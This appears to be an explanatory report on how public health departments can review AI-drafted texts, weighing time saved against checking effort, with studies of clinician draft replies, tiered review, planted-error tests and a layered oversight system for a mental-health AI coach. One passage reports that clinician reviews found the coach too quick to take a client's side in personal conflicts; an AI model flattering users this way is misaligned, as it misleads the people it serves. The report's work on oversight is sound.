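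CDC estimates that its internal chatbot saves more than 41,000 staff hours a year, mostly on writing and coding. The estimate combines records of how much staff used the chatbot, and for what, with industry benchmarks for time saved on such tasks. The analysis is unpublished, and CDC's list of inputs includes neither timings of its own staff nor time spent checking the output, although the benchmarks may allow for checking.

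It is also unclear what period the hours cover. On another page, CDC gives 41,460 hours without calling them annual. CDC says it based the annual figure on a fiscal year. GovCIO Media's *AI drives federal efficiency gains but magnifies existing challenges* dates the analysis to June 2025, before that fiscal year ended.

The 41,460 hours work out to about four for each of the 10,000 staff who have used the chatbot. MeriTalk reports that an official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services claimed savings of 5.5 hours per person per week, which over a year is roughly 60 times as much. The two agencies may have counted users differently, but a gap this wide suggests that the estimation method matters a great deal. Neither figure helps a health department estimate how long it takes to produce and check a press release.

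Hospitals have better data, because their record systems log when a clinician opens a message and sends a reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City. From October 2023 to August 2024, the system drafted a reply to every patient message, and the professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. The median response took 331 seconds when they used a draft and 355 when they didn't, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

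Time spent reading unused drafts reduces the 24-second saving. For every 100 drafts shown, about 19 saved 24 seconds each, or roughly 470 seconds in all. Spending six seconds on each of the other 81 would cancel that saving. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply. The professionals may have picked drafts for the easier messages, in which case the drafts themselves saved less than 24 seconds.

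A realistic estimate is that reading a draft adds about six seconds per message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) followed 122 physicians in San Diego, 52 of whom received drafts. Reading time rose by 21.8%, or about six seconds on a typical message. Writing time fell by 5.9%, or about four seconds, though that drop could be due to chance. Replies also got 17.9% longer.

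*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports inconsistent time savings in other live pilots too, though many clinicians felt less burdened. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one pilot in which clinicians used 20% of the drafts and saved no measurable time, but their scores for workload and exhaustion fell. That is a benefit, but it doesn't give clinicians more time to check drafts.

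### How much of a draft would an expert keep?

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing AI drafts would need but did not time it. Of 146,000 conversations from the patient portal of a rural US hospital system, they used 144,000 to train models and built their tests from the remaining 2,000. A judge model compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and counted what the clinician would have had to add and delete.

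The best commercial setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain, covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of its own text matched their replies. The combined score was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as 26% less editing. This result comes from 100 partly synthetic messages, so it is less certain than the figure of 146,000 conversations suggests.

Another clinician's reply, used as a draft, scored 0.24, so much of the mismatch comes from clinicians' different preferences. A low score doesn't mean that the AI drafts were wrong. A health department that has already agreed on its standard wording should need fewer edits for preference.

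Some of the differences did matter. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies, but in only 2% of replies from models without special adaptation. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a message from a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea. The AI draft contained advice about adjusting her diet to her reflux medication, but a physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

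Dartmouth also warns that editing may take physicians longer than writing. The study didn't measure this, and the hospital system doesn't use these models for live messages. Tim Burdick, a co-author and family doctor, guesses that drafts help substantially when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. If they have to edit 75%, he thinks starting from scratch might be quicker.

Newer tools may be getting closer to his 30%. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from the tool built into Epic's health record software averaged 2.38, while those from two systems managed by the researchers' institution averaged 1.46 and 1.41. These scores are the clinicians' impressions of effort,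 and nobody timed the editing.

### A break-even calculation

An AI draft saves time if it shortens drafting by more than it lengthens review and correction. The next table applies this to one press release. All the times are assumptions, which a department should replace with its own figures.

| Minutes for one press release | A person writes it | AI drafts it, specialist checks every claim | AI drafts it, specialist reads it once |
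|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, including the prompt | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Reviewing | 25 | 45 | 10 |
| Correcting | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 125 | 80 | 30 |

AI saves 45 minutes with a careful check, and would break even if review and correction took 110 minutes. A social media post leaves much less time for review. If a person takes 10 minutes to write a post and 3 to check it, and prompting the AI takes 3, the AI version breaks even at 10 minutes of review and correction. Confirming a single vaccine age on the state's website could take most of that time.

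The press officer saves 75 minutes on drafting each release, but the specialist spends 20 more minutes reviewing it, because the officer no longer works through the sources while writing. With 10 hours a month for review, the specialist can check 13 AI drafts or 24 releases written by people. If her review time limits how many releases the department can publish, using AI drafts lowers that number even though each release takes less total staff time.

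### Can an agency have full oversight and full savings?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that meaningful oversight takes "precisely the time, attention, and expertise that adoption was supposed to free up". They write about policing, where forces want general-purpose AI to summarize evidence and draft reports. To find an error in such a summary, they reason, a reviewer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case she didn't need the AI, or work it out herself, which repeats the job the AI was supposed to do.

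The conclusion is literally true, since any check takes some time. In the press release example, replacing a single quick reading with the careful check reduces the time saved from 95 minutes to 45. But the argument is meant to show more than this, and its weak step is assuming that checking a text takes about as much work as producing it.

That assumption is false for a routine notice about a flu clinic. The notice has a date, an address, opening hours and a phone number, and a colleague can compare them with the clinic list in two minutes. Writing the notice in friendly, plain language, with versions for three social media sites, might take half an hour. The department can therefore check everything and keep nearly all the time that AI drafting saves.

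Reviewing an AI draft of an outbreak advisory takes most of the thinking that writing one would, because the reviewer has to establish who is at risk, what the state recommends today and what the draft has left out. The AI saves her only the phrasing. That may still save 20 minutes on a bad day, but she would have to skip the check to save the two hours a director might expect.

Prior knowledge of the content can make even long texts quick to check. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* is a meta-analysis of 17 studies, mostly about clinical notes, that counted the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing. Sixteen found that AI reduced documentation time, while the one about inbox messages found no significant change. A doctor checking a note has just had the conversation it describes, so she knows what it should contain. The pooled estimate of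 time saved is probably too high, because the pattern of results suggests that some less favorable studies went unpublished. Still, a department can expect to save more time on the minutes of a meeting the reviewer attended than on a summary of 40 papers she hasn't read.

According to CDC, staff at a state health department reported that AI could summarize a planning session and identify its themes in about 1.5 hours, compared with an estimated seven hours by hand. Staff still checked the themes and clarified poor audio. Someone who had missed the session would have found it much harder to notice a missing theme.

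### Tiered review

If careful checking is quick for some texts and slow for others, a department has good reason to use tiered review and save the long checks for the riskiest texts.

*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes a system in which software helps decide which texts a person must review. Its example is plain-language medication instructions. The software scores each text for readability and faithfulness to its source, compares doses and timing with structured medication data, and looks for missing warnings. If a text fails a test, a person must review it before release. For the other texts, supervisors monitor overall patterns, such as how often the software raises an alarm. The researchers have built the system but haven't reported a test with users.

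Comparing doses is the most convincing part of the software check, because software can reliably tell 5 milligrams from 50. Scores for how closely two texts match in meaning are less reliable. A department should therefore let software move a text to a stricter review tier but never to a looser one. Any text that gives a dose, an age limit or emergency instructions should go to a specialist, regardless of the software's result.

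Relins and Birks object that nobody can say in advance which uses are high-stakes. A summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is at risk. The same thing happens in health departments, for example when the press office copies a figure on heat deaths from meeting notes. This is a good reason to set the tier by use instead of by document, and to review a text again when it gets a new use. Tiers are still worth keeping, because a specialist who must treat everything as high-stakes will end up skimming everything.

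They also point out that many low-stakes uses can add up to a large effect. A department can guard against this by giving the full check to one in 20 low-tier texts, chosen at random. No trial supports any particular set of tiers for this work, but specialists' limited time is almost enough reason on its own to use tiers.

### Approved sources and a table of claims

A department can prevent some errors before review by drafting only from approved sources. The press officer attaches the current state guidance and the list of clinic sites, and tells the model to use nothing else. In a stricter version, specialists approve a library of standard sentences with blanks for places and dates. The model arranges these sentences and writes the text that connects them. Document comparison software then highlights all wording that differs from the library, and the reviewer concentrates on that wording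 and on what was filled into the blanks.

The strict version should work well for facts that rarely change, because a specialist has already checked any sentence that matches the library. Attaching guidance is less dependable, since the model can still leave out an exception. Seegmiller and colleagues gave their local models five relevant examples, and the average score rose only from 0.10 to 0.13 on one test set and from 0.16 to 0.18 on another. But examples mostly teach a model what a reply should look like, so current guidance in the prompt should improve accuracy more.

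Keeping the library of approved wording current takes about 33 hours a year if it has 50 entries and a specialist spends 10 minutes on each every quarter. Without that upkeep, an outdated vaccine age will appear in every draft that uses the entry, and checking the draft against the approved wording won't catch it. The library also helps least with outbreak advisories, where an error would do the most harm, because they need sentences that nobody has written yet.

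A table linking claims to sources saves the reviewer time. Each row has a claim from the draft, the passage that supports it, a link and the date of the source. Suppose a release makes 20 claims and the specialist needs two minutes to find the passage for each, or 40 minutes in all. If the press officer has already filled in the table, the specialist might need 45 seconds per claim, or 15 minutes in all. The press officer has to find the passages instead, but has more time for it than the specialist.

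If the model fills in the table, the reviewer still has to open every link. A neat table can also make it look as if somebody has already checked the claims. An empty column for the reviewer's initials helps, as does starting with rows for the points the text must cover. A row for "pregnancy" with no claim beside it shows that the text left pregnancy out. The evidence for such tables is indirect, mainly the finding that people defer more to AI when its output is hard to check.

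### Automatic citation checks

Software can look up every reference in library databases within minutes, even for a document with 500 footnotes, and it should catch most references to papers that don't exist. This check has the best ratio of benefit to effort of all the remedies for a long report. Checking only that links work is much weaker, as the Newfoundland and Labrador plan showed.

The software will wrongly flag real documents that the databases don't list, such as a county's own reports, and somebody has to look these up by hand. The greater danger is that reviewers will take the absence of flags as proof that the cited works support the text. Even the program that compared claims with heart disease guidelines accepted some wrong figures, so a person should read the source for any claim that readers might act on.

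### Why a second reader helps less than expected

A second reader will probably catch some of the errors the first one missed. The second reader should work without seeing the first reader's verdict, because a colleague's approval can sway a reviewer just as AI advice can. A second reader adds less if both readers tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose two people read the same 30 drafts, each draft contains one serious error, and each reader catches a third of the errors, the rate in Biro and colleagues' study. The first reader catches 10. If the two readers miss errors independently, the second catches a third of the remaining 20, which brings the total to nearly 17.

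Now suppose that 12 of the errors contradict a source that both readers know well, and each reader catches nine of these. The other 18 come from an outdated web page that both readers trust, and each reader catches only one of them, by chance. Each reader still catches 10 of the 30 errors, but the second reader adds only about two from the first group and one from the second, so together they catch about 13. The second reader takes as long as in the earlier example but adds fewer than half as many corrections.

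In general, if each reader misses a share m of the errors, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

ρ measures how closely the two readers' misses coincide. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both readers miss exactly the same errors. In the example with the outdated page, ρ is about 0.5.

A department can lower ρ by giving the two readers different jobs. One can check claims against the national guidance while the other phones the state health department and lists what the notice should contain. A nurse and an epidemiologist will probably miss fewer of the same errors than two epidemiologists who trained together. Asking a second AI model to check the draft could also help, but models trained on the same outdated web pages may share the error. Because a second reader doubles the review time, only top-tier drafts should get one.

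### Committing to a judgment first

A reviewer can guard against anchoring on the draft by writing down her own answer before she reads it. For a boil-water notice, she might note how long to boil the water, who needs extra advice and how residents will learn that the notice is over. Writing these notes takes about five minutes. She then compares them with the draft and checks the source to settle any differences.

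This has some experimental support. Jerry and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept AI advice, can reduce overreliance. They studied AI-assisted decisions, so the finding applies better to deciding what parents should do than to spotting a wrong phone number. A milder method, showing physicians a warning cue next to AI advice, also helped in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1.

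Writing down an answer before reading the draft can backfire if the reviewer's memory is wrong and she defends it. An immunization nurse who writes "first dose at 12 months" might change a correct sentence about giving an early dose during an outbreak. She should use her notes to decide what to check, then consult the source to see whether she or the draft is right.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

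A department can measure its catch rate by hiding known errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers correct. Biro and colleagues measured physicians' catch rate in much the same way. The planted errors should include the kinds that matter most, such as an outdated recommendation, a wrong denominator, an invented quotation and a missing warning. Old advisories are the safest material, because nobody will publish them by accident. If a department uses current drafts, one person has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before sign-off.

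The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 6 of 12, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 75%. If they catch 20 of 40, the range narrows to about 35% to 65%. A small department could reach 40 errors over a year by planting errors in one old text each week.

Planting errors in current drafts can also help a manager estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers correct 12 of 20 planted errors and find 9 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same 60% rate, the drafts contained about 15, and about 6 remain. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, which they probably are when someone invents them in a hurry.

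Planted errors are a good way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but it is less clear that they make reviewers more careful. Staff who know a text may contain one have a reason to keep looking, though they may pay less attention to texts they think are real. Managers should also avoid punishing individuals for low scores, which often reflect a time limit the manager set.

### A correction plan

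Some errors will get through any of these arrangements. A plan for correcting published errors reduces the number of people who act on them. If 500 people an hour read an advisory, correcting it after two hours instead of 12 spares 5,000 readers the wrong advice.

The correction plan should name someone who can change the website at night and list everywhere the text went, including translations and newsrooms. The correction should state what was wrong, because a parent who has already read "too young for the vaccine" won't notice if the sentence disappears. The text also needs a phone number or address for reporting mistakes. Writing the plan takes perhaps an hour, and most of it can be reused. Its main weakness is that it depends on someone reporting the error, and omissions often go unreported.

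### Chatbots, whose answers nobody can approve first

For a chatbot, most of these remedies have to apply to the whole system instead of to each answer. The most detailed example comes from mental health. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US company Grow Therapy oversees an AI coach that patients use between therapy sessions. Patients have had more than 350,000 conversations with it.

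The first layer comes before release. Psychologists wrote instructions that forbid the coach to diagnose, adjust treatment or handle a crisis. The company then tested the coach on simulated conversations, including one in which a client asking about anxiety gradually reveals that he is taking extra doses of his medication. The second layer is a separate model that checks every message for signs of danger during each conversation. If it finds a serious one, the system pauses the chat, shows a crisis line and alerts the patient's therapist.

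In the third layer, another model scores every conversation afterwards. Clinicians read those with safety alerts first, and take larger samples of low-scoring and unusually long conversations. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Their reviews found that the system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, and that the coach was too quick to take a client's side in personal conflicts.

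Three of the five researchers work for the company, and these examples can't show how many dangerous conversations all three layers missed. The random sample is still essential, because clinicians who read only flagged conversations learn nothing about the ones the software wrongly passed.

If a health department's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month and 1% contain a wrong answer, a nurse who reads 300 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At two minutes each, the reading takes 10 hours. But if a dangerous answer occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the same sample has only about a 26% chance of including one. She should therefore also read every conversation on a few risky subjects, such as infant vaccines or medicine doses, or have the chatbot pass those questions to a person.

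A health department usually has no therapist to alert, and it may not know who received a wrong answer. It should limit the chatbot to approved answers wherever possible and decide in advance which errors would make it switch the chatbot off. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed, 2026) includes retiring systems among the capabilities a public health agency needs. Nine experts rated the framework favorably, but no agency has tested it.

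### Dividing five hours among four texts

Suppose a department has five hours of staff time this week to review four AI drafts: a social media post about flu clinic hours, a press release on the start of the respiratory virus season, a training module for nurses on measles exposure, and an advisory about a measles outbreak. Splitting the time equally would give each draft 75 minutes.

To see why that is wasteful, suppose the post has a 1% chance of a serious error that would mislead 100 people, and the advisory has a 10% chance of one that would mislead 500. Without review, the post would mislead 1 person on average and the advisory would mislead 50. Raising the catch rate from one third to two thirds would spare an average of about 17 people for the advisory, but only about 0.3 for the post. These numbers are invented, but the advisory would still take priority if they were wrong by a factor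 of 10.

A better split might look like this:

| Text | Minutes | How staff spend them |
|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 10 | A colleague who didn't write the prompt checks the date, place, hours and link against the clinic list |
| Press release | 50 | The press officer fills in the claims table (15), a specialist checks it (25), the health officer approves her quotation (5), and the communications director signs off (5) |
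| Training module | 100 | A specialist answers the quiz before seeing the key (40) and checks the slides against the protocol (40), then a clinic nurse tries one scenario (20) |
| Outbreak advisory | 140 | A specialist lists what it must contain (10) and checks every claim (45), a second reader works separately and phones the state (45), a translator checks the Spanish version (25), and the health officer signs off and confirms the correction plan (15) |

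The training module gets twice as much review time as the press release because its errors could last for years. It has no urgent deadline, so the specialist can check it in several sittings. Splitting up the review should help, since Scult and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to stay alert to rare events for more than 30 minutes.

The advisory is urgent, but its two readers can work at the same time. The English version could be ready about 70 minutes after the draft arrives, and the Spanish one 25 minutes later. A department with only one specialist could ask the state or a neighboring county to do the second reading, ideally under an agreement made before the outbreak.

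If even 70 minutes is too long, the department should shorten the advisory before it cuts back on checking. Four sentences can tell people where they may have caught measles, who is most at risk, what to do now and which number to call. Those sentences would contain perhaps eight claims, which two people can check properly in 20 minutes. The department can publish the rest in the afternoon.
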